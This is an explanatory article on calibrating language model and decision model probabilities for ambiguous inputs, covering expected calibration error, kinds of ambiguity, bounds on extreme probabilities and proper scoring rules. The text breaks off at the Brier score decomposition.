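# Calibration of language model probabilities on ambiguous inputs

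## What do calibration and ambiguity mean for a language model?

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. People who build software on these models usually want the probability that an answer is right, rather than the probability of the text. That probability should at least be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right. Of all the answers a calibrated model gives with probability 0.8, about 80% are correct. Meteorologists judged rain forecasts this way long before there were language models.

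Calibration is a simple idea when every question has one right answer, but many inputs don't have one. Suppose a customer writes to a company, "I was charged twice. What can you do about it?" The company's software has to decide whether this message asks for a refund. Of one hundred careful readers, 60 say that it does, and 40 say that the customer only wants to know the options. Let p*(x) be the true probability of an answer given the input x, and let q(x) be the probability the model states. If the target is the judgement of a reader picked at random from the hundred, then p*(x) = 0.6 for "refund".

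*Decision Models in Hugging Face* (Gosthipaty and Lysandre, 2026) uses this message for the same kind of task: "I was charged twice for my subscription. I need a refund today." Hardly any reader would hesitate over the answer, so p* is close to 1. The invented message, by contrast, is an ambiguous input, which means that the available information leaves more than one answer with a real chance of being correct or chosen.

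### Measuring calibration

A single message can't show whether 0.6 was a good probability, because one reader answers only yes or no. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) describes calibration as a property of groups of predictions. Checking it involves collecting many forecasts and their outcomes, sorting the forecasts into bins of similar stated probability, and comparing the average stated probability in each bin with the observed frequency. A reliability diagram plots observed frequency on the vertical axis against average stated probability on the horizontal axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean that the stated probabilities are too high.

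The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram as one number, the average gap across bins, weighted by each bin's share of the forecasts. Here are ten invented forecasts of "refund", each for a different message. Each forecast has one sampled label, which is one reader's answer (1 for refund, 0 for no refund).

| Bin | Stated probabilities | Labels | Mean stated | Observed frequency | Gap |
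|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.05, 0.15 | 0, 0 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.45, 0.50, 0.50, 0.55 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.85, 0.90, 0.90, 0.95 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

The ECE is (2 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.00 + 4 × 0.15) / 10 = 0.08. Ten forecasts are far too few for that figure to be reliable. Four labels can only produce a frequency of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so even if 0.9 is the right forecast for all four items, that bin will show a gap of at least 0.10. Brom and Weigang therefore warn that ECE comes out too high when bins hold few items. ECE also changes with the choice of bins, and they report it alongside the Brier score and log loss, which penalise each forecast separately. Most published ECE figures cover only the model's top answer, so a 0.05 for "refund" is counted as a 0.95 for "no refund".

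Islam (2026) ran the check on a commercial model called Jev in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, using messages much like the invented one. Jev was right on 97.5% of the answers it gave with probability 1.0, but on only 44% of those it gave with probability between 0.6 and 0.7. The point for that second group is well below the diagonal.

A calibration result applies only to the set of messages it was measured on. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, points out that calibration depends on the data as much as on the model. Suppose that most people who write the double-charge message at one company want a refund, while most at another have already been refunded and want an explanation. A model that sees only the text gives the same probability that the sender wants a refund at both companies, so it can match the actual frequency at one of them at most.

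A stricter requirement is that q(x) equal p*(x) on every input. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, distinguish it from ordinary calibration and show that common explanations blur the two. "An event given 70% should happen 70% of the time" can mean that the model is right on 70% of the test inputs where it gives its answer 70%, or that 70% of people choose the label for one particular text. Meeting the stricter requirement guarantees calibration, but the reverse is not true. Suppose p* is 0.9 for half the messages and 0.3 for the rest. A model that gives 0.6 to all of them is calibrated over the set but wrong about every message.

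### Four kinds of ambiguity

What counts as "correct" depends on why the input leaves several answers open.

Some questions can be read in several ways. Tahir (2026), in *Build your own decision model*, asked a small open-weight model, Qwen3-1.7B, where one would most likely find a bat, and offered a cave, a baseball game, an attic, a zoo and a sporting goods store as answers. An answer is correct if it fits what the asker meant, so the probability that it is correct is the probability of each reading times the probability of the answer under that reading, summed over all readings. If 70% of askers mean the animal, and "cave" is right for 80% of those and for nobody else, then the model should give "cave" a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

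A model that can reply freely can also ask for clarification. Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, created 539 ambiguous questions by removing context from clear ones until annotators found no reading meaningfully more likely than another. They counted only a request for clarification as correct, and marked a reply that committed to an answer wrong even if it matched the answer to the original question.

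A question can also be clear and have several acceptable answers, as in Goloburda and colleagues' example of naming an animal that lives in the desert. A reply is then correct if it is any one of the acceptable answers. Suppose a model would reply "camel" with probability 0.4, "scorpion" with 0.3, "fennec fox" with 0.25 and "penguin" with 0.05. No single reply has a probability as high as one half, but the chance that the reply will be correct is 0.95, and a model that has just written "camel" can rightly assign a probability near 1 to that answer being correct. Methods that treat variation between attempts as uncertainty go wrong here because they count the spread across correct answers as a sign of possible error.

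Competent people also differ on some judgements. Baan and colleagues' examples are whether a text is hate speech, what emotion it expresses, and whether one sentence follows from another. People can disagree on these without anyone having misread the text, and no later event will show who was right. "Correct" can only mean the answer that a member of some stated population would give, and p* is the share of that population who would give it. The 60 readers out of 100 are an example. p* also depends on which population is chosen. A company's billing staff might split 80 to 20 over a message that divides the public 60 to 40. Many datasets don't show the split because they contain only one annotation per text, or only the majority label, which is the answer most annotators chose.

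The last kind is an outcome that the input does not determine. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated* (Lovering et al., 2025) mentions rolling a pair with two dice. The correct answer is whatever happens, and p* is 1/6 because 6 of the 36 combinations are pairs. The input also doesn't determine whether the double-charged customer will cancel within a month, but there are no combinations to count, so p* has to be estimated from past customers.

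One message can involve several of these at once. The double-charge message has two readings, readers disagree about which to prefer, and what the customer would accept is unknown. Anyone assigning it a probability must first specify what the probability measures, because the share of readers who see a refund request can differ from the share of senders who want a refund.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

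Researchers commonly divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty remains given the input, even for someone with full knowledge of the task. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. The 60–40 split is aleatoric, because training the model further will not make the hundred readers agree. Suppose instead that a model's training data did not include the word "reimburse", and the model gives 0.5 to "Please reimburse me". Every competent reader knows that this is a request for money back, so the model's uncertainty is epistemic, and training can remove it.

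The words "given the input" matter in that definition because how much uncertainty is irreducible depends on what the input includes. Let the target be whether the sender of the double-charge message wants a refund. Suppose that half of senders opened the refund page on the company's website before writing, and that 95% of them want a refund, compared with 25% of the others. Overall, 60% of senders want a refund, so a model given only the text should give 0.6. A model also given the browsing record should give 0.95 for senders who opened the page and 0.25 for the rest, even though the message is the same.

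Whether a question is ambiguous depends on the information available. Goloburda and colleagues made clear questions ambiguous by deleting context, and a user's reply to a clarifying question does the reverse by adding context. Goloburda and colleagues do not classify ambiguous input as aleatoric uncertainty, because it appears irreducible only when a system cannot ask for clarification.

### Four ways to get a probability

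There are four common ways to obtain q(x) from a language model, and for one message they can yield four different numbers.

The most direct way to get a probability from a language model is to use its token probabilities. A token is a word or a fragment of one, and the model computes a probability for each possible next token. Given the customer's message and the options "A: refund" and "B: no refund", a model might assign 0.48 to "A" and 0.32 to "B", with the remaining 0.20 on other ways to begin a reply. Dividing the first two by their sum, 0.80, gives 0.6 and 0.4. *LightDecision-1* (2026) uses this procedure for the ordinary language models in its comparisons. For an answer several tokens long, the token probabilities are multiplied together, which penalises length. Three tokens at 0.9 each, for example, come to 0.73. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation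 and Calibration of Large Language Models*, therefore take the geometric mean, which gives 0.9 in this example.

These numbers describe which text is likely to come next, which can differ greatly from the chance that an answer is correct. Tahir's model gave "cave" a probability of 0.9978 for the bat question. On 1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it gave two thirds of its answers a probability above 0.9. Those probabilities averaged 0.99, but 70% of the answers were correct. Tahir then applied temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by one fitted number, in this case about 3.8. The ECE calculated from his bins fell from roughly 0.29 to 0.04. The model still got the same 725 questions right because the division doesn't change the order of the options. The same scaling would lower the probability of "cave" in the bat question to about 0.7.

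A simpler method is to ask the model to write a number for its confidence next to its answer. This number is text like the rest of the reply, and *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (2026) raises the possibility that it is only weakly linked to the computations that drive the model's choices. Tao and colleagues compared written numbers with token probabilities across 80 models. They also had a separate model rate the confidence expressed by hedging words such as "probably" in the answer. On a hard multiple-choice exam, these ratings were better calibrated than either the written numbers or the token probabilities.

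Repeated sampling estimates a model's probability for an answer from its replies alone. If 12 of 20 replies to the same question are "refund", the estimate is 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.11. The result depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how far the model departs from its most likely token. If the model's own probability for "refund" is 0.6, the share of "refund" replies approaches 0.6 in the long run at temperature 1 and 0.69 at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, all 20 replies are the same.

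The fourth source is a decision model, which takes text and fixed answer options and returns a probability for each option instead of writing anything. The company TypeSafe AI released Jev, the one Islam tested, in September 2026; in Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, its founder presents calibrated probabilities as the purpose of its training. OpenAI followed with a service for questions with bounded answers, which it describes in *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026). As *StartLux-Decision* (2026) explains, the probabilities in open-weight decision models come from a dedicated output layer or from a language model's ordinary scores. Either way a raw score z for each of K options becomes a probability through the softmax function:

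p_k = exp(z_k / T) / [exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

T is the temperature that temperature scaling adjusts. The resulting probabilities always sum to 1 over the listed options, so if the right answer isn't listed, the wrong ones get all the probability.

Part of the disagreement between these methods comes from reasoning. If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, 12 of 20 runs might settle on "refund" and 8 on "no refund". In each run, the reasoning nearly determines the answer that follows, so the token probability of that answer is perhaps 0.99, even though only 0.6 of the samples say "refund". *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) trained a decision model on the outputs of a reasoning model, using its answer distributions with and without reasoning. If the top answer had a probability under 0.8 without reasoning, *GLiDE* averaged the two distributions; otherwise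 it used the one without reasoning. An answer with a probability of 0.6 without reasoning and 0.99 with it would therefore get a training target of about 0.8.

The order of the options can also affect a model's answer. Lovering and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini often picked the first of two options regardless of their implied likelihoods, while Llama-3.1-8B favoured the second. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) makes indifference to the order of the options a design requirement and notes that prompted language models often violate it.

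Finally, the methods may be measuring different events. For the desert animal, a token probability of 0.4 for "camel" and a written 99% that "camel" is correct can both be accurate. The same label can also refer to different measures. Brom and Weigang found three different formulas behind the word "confidence" in two decision models. For the refund message, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, Jev rescales the highest probability so that an even split counts as 0, and would report 0.2. The open-weight model Laya returns the highest probability, 0.6, under one name and, under the plain name "confidence", a measure based on entropy (how evenly the probability is spread), which is 0.03 here.

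## Must a calibrated model avoid extreme probabilities on ambiguous inputs?

A calibrated model cannot give an ambiguous input a probability of exactly 0 or 1, but it can come close to either. If clear messages greatly outnumber ambiguous ones, a model can give 0.96 to every message on which readers split 60 to 40 and still be calibrated, because calibration only constrains the average over all messages given the same probability.

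### The average behind a stated probability

Suppose a model gives "refund" a probability of 0.8 for 100 different messages, each with one sampled label. A message with p* = 0.9 gets the label "refund" with probability 0.9, and a message with p* = 0.7 gets it with probability 0.7. The expected share of "refund" labels is therefore the average of the hundred values of p*. Calibration requires that share to be 0.8. With Y = 1 when the sampled label is "refund" and Y = 0 otherwise,

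E[Y | q(X) = q] = E[p*(X) | q(X) = q] = q

The first equality holds for any model, and the second is the definition of calibration. A calibrated classifier's output therefore equals the average true probability over all inputs that receive the same score. Machine learning papers commonly mistake this output for the true probability for each input, and *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) uses the same identity to correct this confusion.

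The rule about exact extremes follows because p* is never greater than 1, so a group of p* values can average 1 only if every one is 1. A single message with p* = 0.6 pulls the average below 1, however clear the others are. The same argument applies at 0.

A displayed probability of 1 may be rounded. Jev's probabilities have two decimals, so its 1.00 covers everything from 0.995 upwards. TypeSafe AI's documentation says that outcomes with probability 1.0 "should occur 100% of the time". Brom and Weigang tested this on short user requests, each with five possible intents. Jev gave 1.00 to 728 of its Portuguese answers and got four of them wrong, so its accuracy on them was 99.45%, and the 95% interval runs from 98.60% to 99.85%. In English, it got four of 780 wrong. Taken literally, the company's statement is false, but the results are compatible with calibrated probabilities of 0.995 or above.

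### How many ambiguous inputs can get a value near 1?

Let the model give the probability q = 1 − e to some group of inputs, and call 1 − p*(x) the shortfall of input x. Shortfalls are never negative, and calibration makes their average e. If a share f of the group has a shortfall of at least d, those inputs alone add at least f × d to the average. So f × d can't be more than e, which gives

f ≤ e / d

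This is Markov's inequality. With d = 0.4, it limits the share of inputs whose p* is 0.6 or lower, and with d = 0.1, it limits the share whose p* is 0.9 or lower.

| Stated probability | Largest share with p* ≤ 0.6 | Largest share with p* ≤ 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 1.25% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 2.5% | 10% |
| 0.96 | 10% | 40% |
| 0.90 | 25% | no limit |
| 0.80 | 50% | no limit |

If Jev is calibrated on the Portuguese requests, then by the first row, at most nine of the 728 answers at 1.00 can have a p* of 0.6 or lower. A symmetric bound applies near 0. Among inputs given 0.04, at most 10% can have a p* of 0.4 or higher.

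Calibration alone does not imply a tighter bound. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 customer messages. In 900 of them the customer plainly asks for a refund, so p* = 1. The other 100 are ambiguous, with p* = 0.6. The model gives "refund" a probability of 0.96 every time. The expected number of "refund" labels is 900 + 60 = 960, so the model is perfectly calibrated. With e = 0.04 and d = 0.4, the bound allows up to 10% of the messages to be this ambiguous, and exactly 10% are. The reliability diagram has a single point, on the diagonal, even though the stated probability is 36 percentage points too high on every ambiguous message.

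The bound limits what fraction of a high-probability group can be ambiguous, but every ambiguous input can still fall in such a group, as in this example. The more clear inputs there are to average them with, the higher the probability they can all get. If a fraction a of all messages has p* = 0.6 and the rest have p* = 1, a model that gives every message the same probability is calibrated when that probability is 1 − 0.4a. This is 0.996 when 1% of messages are ambiguous and 0.8 when half are. When all messages are ambiguous, 0.6 is the only calibrated probability.

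### Small errors overall, large errors on the ambiguous inputs

Real models are only roughly calibrated, so their errors on ambiguous inputs can be larger. Suppose that "refund" is correct for 99% of the 900 clear messages and 60% of the 100 ambiguous ones, and that the model gives it a probability of 0.99 for every message. The expected number of correct answers is 891 + 60 = 951, so the ECE is 0.99 − 0.951 = 0.039. On the ambiguous messages alone, the stated probability is 39 points too high. The ECE is much smaller because the clear messages have no calibration error and the ambiguous ones make up only 10% of the total, which gives 0.1 × 0.39 = 0.039. If only 2% of the messages were ambiguous, the same 39-point error would add less than one point to the ECE.

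A model's ECE can be much larger on part of the data than it is overall. After temperature scaling, the multilingual version of Laya had an ECE of 0.045 on all of Brom and Weigang's Portuguese requests, but 0.312 on the requests about dates and times. Small groups inflate the ECE, so part of that difference is noise.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel when subjects are combined. Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, measured the calibration of LLaMA-65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The ECE for the whole exam was lower than the ECE for most subjects, because stated probabilities were too high in some subjects and too low in others. In an example with five subjects, the combined ECE was 0.02, and the ECE for each subject was higher.

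Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for badly calibrated regions without relying on predefined groups such as exam subjects. They trained a small network to place inputs with similar errors near each other, then averaged the difference between outcome and stated probability over each input's neighbours. They applied this to twelve language models on four benchmarks. In 18 of the 48 combinations, the calibration error in the worst region was at least 0.06 higher than the error for the whole test set, and that region held 41% of the test cases on average.

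One of the four benchmarks, HH-RLHF, is more directly relevant to ambiguity because the model has to predict which of two replies a human annotator preferred. Qwen3-8B looked only moderately miscalibrated on it overall, but it was strongly overconfident on some comparisons and strongly underconfident on others. Each comparison has only one preference label, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the model was overconfident on the comparisons people disagree about.

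### Calibration without resolution

The model that gives 0.96 to all 1,000 messages is a base-rate forecaster, which ignores the input and always predicts the overall frequency of the answer. Such a forecaster is always calibrated because the average of p* over all inputs is the base rate. Google's PAIR research group gives the example of a place where it rains on half the days of the year. A forecast of 0.5 every day is perfectly calibrated there, but it is useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella.

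Many other calibrated forecasters lie between this one and p*. A forecaster that sorts the inputs into groups and gives each input the average p* of its group is calibrated, however the groups are chosen. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines calibration for models that generate text by the corresponding construction, and notes that even a uniform distribution over all possible outputs satisfies this definition.

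These forecasters differ in resolution, which is how far their probabilities separate cases whose true frequencies differ. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* illustrates this with an image classifier that is right half the time. One model of its reliability gives every image a 0.5 chance of being classified correctly. A second gives 0.6 to half of the images and 0.4 to the rest, and a third divides the images into different halves and gives them 0.8 and 0.2. All three are calibrated if the classifier's accuracy in each group matches the probability given to that group. If a person takes over whenever the probability is below 0.5, the classifier's accuracy on the remaining images is 50% with the first model, 60% with the second and 80% with the third.

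Resolution doesn't require calibration either. A fourth model in the same article gives 0.9 to the half with 80% accuracy and 0.7 to the half with 20% accuracy. Both probabilities are too high, but a threshold of 0.8 separates the two halves just as well. The user needs labelled examples to find that threshold, but can set one for a calibrated model from its probabilities alone.

In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) find that a base-rate forecaster, which ignores the input, has a higher expected log loss than one that states p*. The difference equals the mutual information between input and outcome, which is all the information about the answer that reading the input could have provided. Proper scoring rules therefore penalise the 0.96 forecaster even though its ECE is zero.

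A model can be calibrated and always choose the best answer even if every probability it gives is wrong. Suppose it gives 0.7 to a group of inputs, and p* is 0.6 for half of them and 0.8 for the other half. The same answer is more probable for every input, so the model always chooses the best one. Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct a classifier of this kind. They also describe a cancer-risk model that gives 0.6 to a group of patients, some of whom certainly have cancer while the others have a 20% chance. If the two subgroups are equally large, the model is calibrated on the whole group but off by 40 percentage points for every patient. The resulting loss is called grouping loss. For the Brier score, it is the average squared difference between p* and the calibrated value, which is 0.4² = 0.16 in the cancer example.

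### On average, within groups, and input by input

Whether a calibrated model must avoid extreme probabilities on ambiguous inputs depends on how strict a form of calibration is required. Suppose that p* is now 0.5 for 50 of the 100 ambiguous messages and 0.7 for the other 50, and that clear and ambiguous messages are treated as two groups.

| Probabilities for "refund" | Calibrated on average | Calibrated within both groups | Correct on every input |
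|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 for all messages | yes | no | no |
| 1 for clear, 0.6 for ambiguous | yes | yes | no |
| 1 for clear, 0.5 or 0.7 for ambiguous | yes | yes | yes |

Calibration within a group applies the usual requirement to that group's members alone. If every p* in the ambiguous group is between 0.4 and 0.6, a model calibrated within that group can't assign its members a probability outside that range, because each probability it assigns must equal the average p* of the members that receive it. Many people seem to have this form of calibration in mind when they expect a calibrated model to be cautious on ambiguous inputs. To apply it, someone must either identify the ambiguous inputs first or demand calibration within a large collection of overlapping groups, which is called multicalibration.

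Requiring the correct probability on every input is stricter still, and one label per input isn't enough to verify it. The ICLR Blogposts article compares the task to replaying the same day many times to see how often it rains. According to Perez-Lebel and colleagues, guarantees for individual inputs are impossible in general. But p* can be estimated for a text if many annotators judge it, and Dai and colleagues write simulated cases for which they can calculate p* exactly.

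### When the model has more information than the readers

A probability of 0.96 may not be too high for a message that divides its readers. The readers saw only the text, and a model with more information may be right to be nearly certain.

The browsing record in the previous section is such a case. With only the text, the best strategy is to guess "refund" every time, which is right for 60% of senders. With the record, one can guess "refund" for the half who opened the refund page, which is right for 95% of them, and "no refund" for the other half, which is right for 75% of them. Overall accuracy is then 85%. Brom and Weigang prove more generally that, for a given share of cases decided automatically, extra information never lowers the highest accuracy that any decision rule can reach. Recalibrating a model or changing its threshold cannot raise that maximum.

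A model that states 0.95 or 0.25 with the record is calibrated, and so is one that states 0.6 without it. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) includes a similar case, in which a forecast uses only one of two available measurements and is perfectly calibrated given that measurement.

The objection is correct only if the extra information bears on the event whose probability the model states. If q is meant to be the share of readers who see a refund request, the browsing record is irrelevant because the readers never saw it, so the right value is still 0.6 and 0.95 is 35 points too high.

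To justify an extreme probability, the information also has to settle the answer. In *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) imagine people looking at Van Gogh's *Starry Night Over the Rhône* and reporting either contentment or sadness, in equal numbers. In one population, those who see a peaceful night feel content, and those who think of a distant home feel sad. A model that knows how a particular viewer interprets the painting can give a probability near 1 to the feeling that viewer will report. In a second population, every viewer is torn between the two feelings, and knowing a viewer's interpretation doesn't help predict the report. Without that knowledge, the correct probability is 0.5 in both populations, so it doesn't distinguish them.

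A model can sometimes infer more from a text than readers can. Suppose a model has learned from a million past support cases that 97% of customers who write "What can you do about it?" want a refund. Then 0.97 is the right probability that the sender wants a refund, even though readers split 60 to 40 over the same words. Finding that many fewer than 97 in 100 such customers want a refund would be evidence against the 0.97, but the readers' disagreement is not.

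The person using the probability may also have information the model doesn't. In a 2024 post on a statistics blog, Jessica Hullman points out that treating a calibrated prediction as the true probability is the best policy only for someone who has no other information about the case. A clerk who can see that the refund went out yesterday shouldn't act on the model's 0.6. Hullman adds that several predictors can all be calibrated and still give different probabilities to the same individual, so calibration can't show that a particular decision was good.

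### Calibration depends on the data

Molas argues that a model calibrated for one company may not be calibrated for another. One possible reason is that the mix of inputs differs. The model that gives 0.96 to everything is calibrated when 10% of messages are ambiguous only because its errors average out. At a company where 40% are ambiguous, the observed frequency falls to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, so the model is 12 points too high on average, although p* hasn't changed for any message. A model that gives 1 to the clear messages and 0.6 to the ambiguous ones is calibrated at both companies, because its probability is correct for each input.

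The value of p* can also change. Suppose 80% of the people who send the double-charge message to one company want a refund, and 30% at another. A model that assigns a probability of 0.55 to wanting a refund is calibrated on an equal mix of messages from the two companies, but is off by 25 points at each. Molas's argument is strongest in this case. It is weaker where the input includes the relevant facts about the company, since the model can then assign different probabilities.

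Jev's calibration varies a lot between datasets. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.003 for identifying languages and 0.015 for SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The ECE was 0.138 for the sentiment of financial news and 0.279 for naming the emotion in a text. Competent readers often disagree about emotion, so ambiguity may explain some of this variation. It can't explain all of it, because the second-highest ECE among the multiple-choice datasets, 0.165, was for a reasoning task in African languages. Language also mattered in Brom and Weigang's tests. They set a threshold on English requests so that at least 95% of the answers above it would be correct, then applied it to 51 other language versions of the data. The answers above the threshold reached 95% accuracy in eight of those versions.

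Differences between datasets can't explain every error, though. Molas also mentions a report that Jev gave a probability of 0.92 to a fair coin landing heads, for which p* is 0.5 in any company's data. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, tested this kind of case with 92 problems in 365 wordings that state the exact probability of a proposition or give enough figures to calculate it. When Jev had to choose between "True" and "False", its probabilities were off by 0.236 on average, and they tended to be very high whenever the true probability was at least one half. When the same problems were put to Jev using its separate question type for yes-or-no judgements, its probabilities were off by 0.082. The information was the same both times, so the larger error comes from the model and the form of the question.

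Molas advises treating Jev's outputs as scores and recalibrating them on a few hundred of one's own labelled examples using Platt scaling, which fits two numbers that turn scores into probabilities. This can make the probabilities right on average for one company's data, but it can't separate inputs that have the same score, because it turns equal scores into equal probabilities. In Brom and Weigang's test, Jev gave one option exactly 1.00 in about three quarters of its answers. A company could learn from its own labels that 1.00 should mean 0.96, but every message that scored 1.00 would then get 0.96, whether it was clear or ambiguous.

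## What do proper scoring rules reward when the answer is uncertain?

The expected calibration error is zero both for a model that gives 0.96 to all 1,000 messages and for one that gives 1 to the clear messages and 0.6 to the ambiguous ones. A scoring rule can distinguish these models. It assigns a number to each stated probability and its outcome, and a model's score is the average of these numbers over many inputs. If the rule is strictly proper, a model gets the best expected score on each input by stating p*, which is 0.6 for the double-charge message. Stating a probability near 0 or 1 for that message gives a worse expected score, even though each label is either yes or no.

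### Definition and proof

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write S(P, Q) for the expected score of a forecaster who states the distribution P when the outcome actually follows Q. Higher scores are better. The rule is proper if

S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. Under a proper rule, a forecaster can't expect to gain by stating anything other than the truth. Under a strictly proper rule, every departure from the truth has an expected cost.

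Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. Suppose a model scores one point whenever the answer it rates more probable matches the label. On the double-charge message, any q above 0.5 scores 0.6 points on average, so reporting 0.51 or 1 scores as well as reporting 0.6.

The Brier score and log loss are penalties, so lower is better. Let L(q) be the expected penalty for giving "refund" the probability q. The label is "refund" with probability p*, which makes the Brier penalty (1 − q)², and otherwise the penalty is q²:

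L(q) = p*(1 − q)² + (1 − p*)q² = q² − 2p*q + p*

The derivative is 2(q − p*), which is zero only at q = p*. The second derivative is 2, so this point is the minimum. An appendix to *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling* (2026) has the same proof. For log loss,

L(q) = −p* ln q − (1 − p*) ln(1 − q)

and the derivative is (q − p*) / [q(1 − q)]. It is negative below p* and positive above it, so q = p* is again the only minimum. For p* = 0.6, the expected penalties are:

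| Stated probability q | Brier score | Excess over q = 0.6 | Log loss | Excess over q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.020 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.673 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.984 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.16 | infinite | infinite |

*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) shows that the Brier excess is (q − p*)², whatever p* is. Small errors therefore add little to the score. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01, and an error of 0.4 adds sixteen times as much. Some published Brier scores are twice as large as these because they sum the squared differences for all the options, as Gneiting and Raftery's formula does. The 0.24 in the table would then be 0.48.

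### How the two rules treat extreme probabilities

The Brier score and log loss both give the true probability the best expected score, but they can rank wrong forecasts differently. Hoessly considers an event with a 10% chance, to which one model gives a probability of 0 and another gives 0.25. The first model has the lower, and so better, expected Brier score (0.10 versus 0.1125). But its expected log loss is infinite, while the second model's is 0.398.

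The derivatives show why. Moving q a little further from p* adds 2(q − p*) per unit to the Brier score and (q − p*) / [q(1 − q)] to log loss. The second denominator shrinks towards zero as q approaches 0 or 1. Suppose a company pays refunds automatically whenever the probability is above some threshold. A threshold of 0.5 is right if a wrong refund costs the company as much as a missed one, and 0.99 is right if a wrong refund costs 99 times as much. Gneiting and Raftery use a result by the statistician Mark Schervish to interpret every proper score for yes-or-no events as a weighted average of the losses at all such thresholds. The Brier score weights them equally, whereas log loss gives the threshold c a weight of 1 / [c(1 − c)], about 25 times as large at 0.99 as at 0.5.

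Log loss therefore suits applications in which false certainty does serious harm, but a few cases can dominate it. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) points out that one case with zero probability on the true class makes the loss infinite. Rounded probabilities cause this in practice. In Brom and Weigang's test, Jev gave 1.00 to 728 Portuguese answers, four of which were wrong. If 1.00 is the stated probability that each answer is correct, the mean Brier score is 0.0055 and the mean log loss is infinite. An evaluator can substitute a number slightly below 1, but the result then depends heavily on the number chosen. With 0.995, the lowest value that rounds to 1.00, the mean log loss is 0.034. With a value 10⁻¹⁵ below 1, it is 0.190.

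### Why the best possible score isn't zero

When q = p*, the expected Brier score is p*(1 − p*), which is 0.24 for the double-charge message. A model that correctly states 0.6 gets a penalty of 0.16 when the label is "refund" and 0.36 when it isn't. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, incorrectly states that the Brier score "can only be zero if a model predicts the true probabilities". On ambiguous inputs, a model can score zero only if it states 0 or 1 every time and happens to match every label. Hoessly regards such a score as a likely sign of overfitting or some other mistake.

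The expected log loss has a similar floor:

expected log loss = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ q)

H(p*) = −p* ln p* − (1 − p*) ln(1 − p*)

KL(p* ‖ q) = p* ln(p*/q) + (1 − p*) ln[(1 − p*)/(1 − q)]

The first term is the entropy of the label distribution, which no forecaster can reduce. The second is the KL divergence, the extra loss from stating q instead of p*. When p* = 0.6 and q = 0.9, the expected log loss is 0.673 + 0.311 = 0.984. The lowest possible expected loss is greatest at p* = 0.5, where it is 0.25 for the Brier score and 0.693 for log loss.

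Better information reduces the minimum expected Brier score. With the browsing record from the earlier example, p* is 0.95 for half of the senders and 0.25 for the other half, so the minimum falls from 0.24 to (0.0475 + 0.1875) / 2 = 0.1175.

The lowest achievable score depends on the inputs, so raw scores can't be compared across datasets with different amounts of ambiguity. Suppose readers split evenly on every message in one dataset and are unanimous on every message in another. A model that gives 0.5 throughout the first dataset matches the readers' split exactly and has a Brier score of 0.25. A model that gives the unanimous answer 0.9 throughout the second has a better Brier score, 0.01, even though its probability is 10 percentage points too low on every message.

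The same reversal occurs in Hoessly's simulations, which use risks estimated from American health survey data. Predictions of osteoporosis that were 0.1 too high had a median Brier score of 0.064, while perfect predictions of smoking had 0.168. The reversal also occurs between two simulated populations that both have an average risk of 50%. Predictions with random errors of up to 0.2 scored 0.179 in the population whose true risks were spread evenly from 0 to 1, while perfect predictions scored 0.200 in the one whose risks were concentrated nearer one half.

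Weather forecasters often try to make scores comparable by reporting a skill score, which is the share of the gap between a reference forecast's score and the ideal score that a model closes. The reference is usually the base rate, and the ideal is usually a forecast that gave probability 1 to what happened. Models can't achieve that ideal on ambiguous inputs. If p* is 0.6 for every message, then the base rate is also 0.6, and a model that reports p* gets a skill score of zero. Gneiting and Raftery add that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper, although for the Brier skill score the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

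If p* is known, the evaluator can subtract the lowest achievable expected loss from the model's expected loss. Dai and colleagues do this in their simulated cases by reporting KL divergence instead of log loss. KL divergence is zero for a perfect model, however ambiguous the cases are.

### What the score is made of

Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split the Brier score into three parts. Group the N forecasts by stated probability, so that group k contains n_k forecasts of P_k, and let f_k be the observed frequency in that group and f the frequency over all forecasts. Then

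Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

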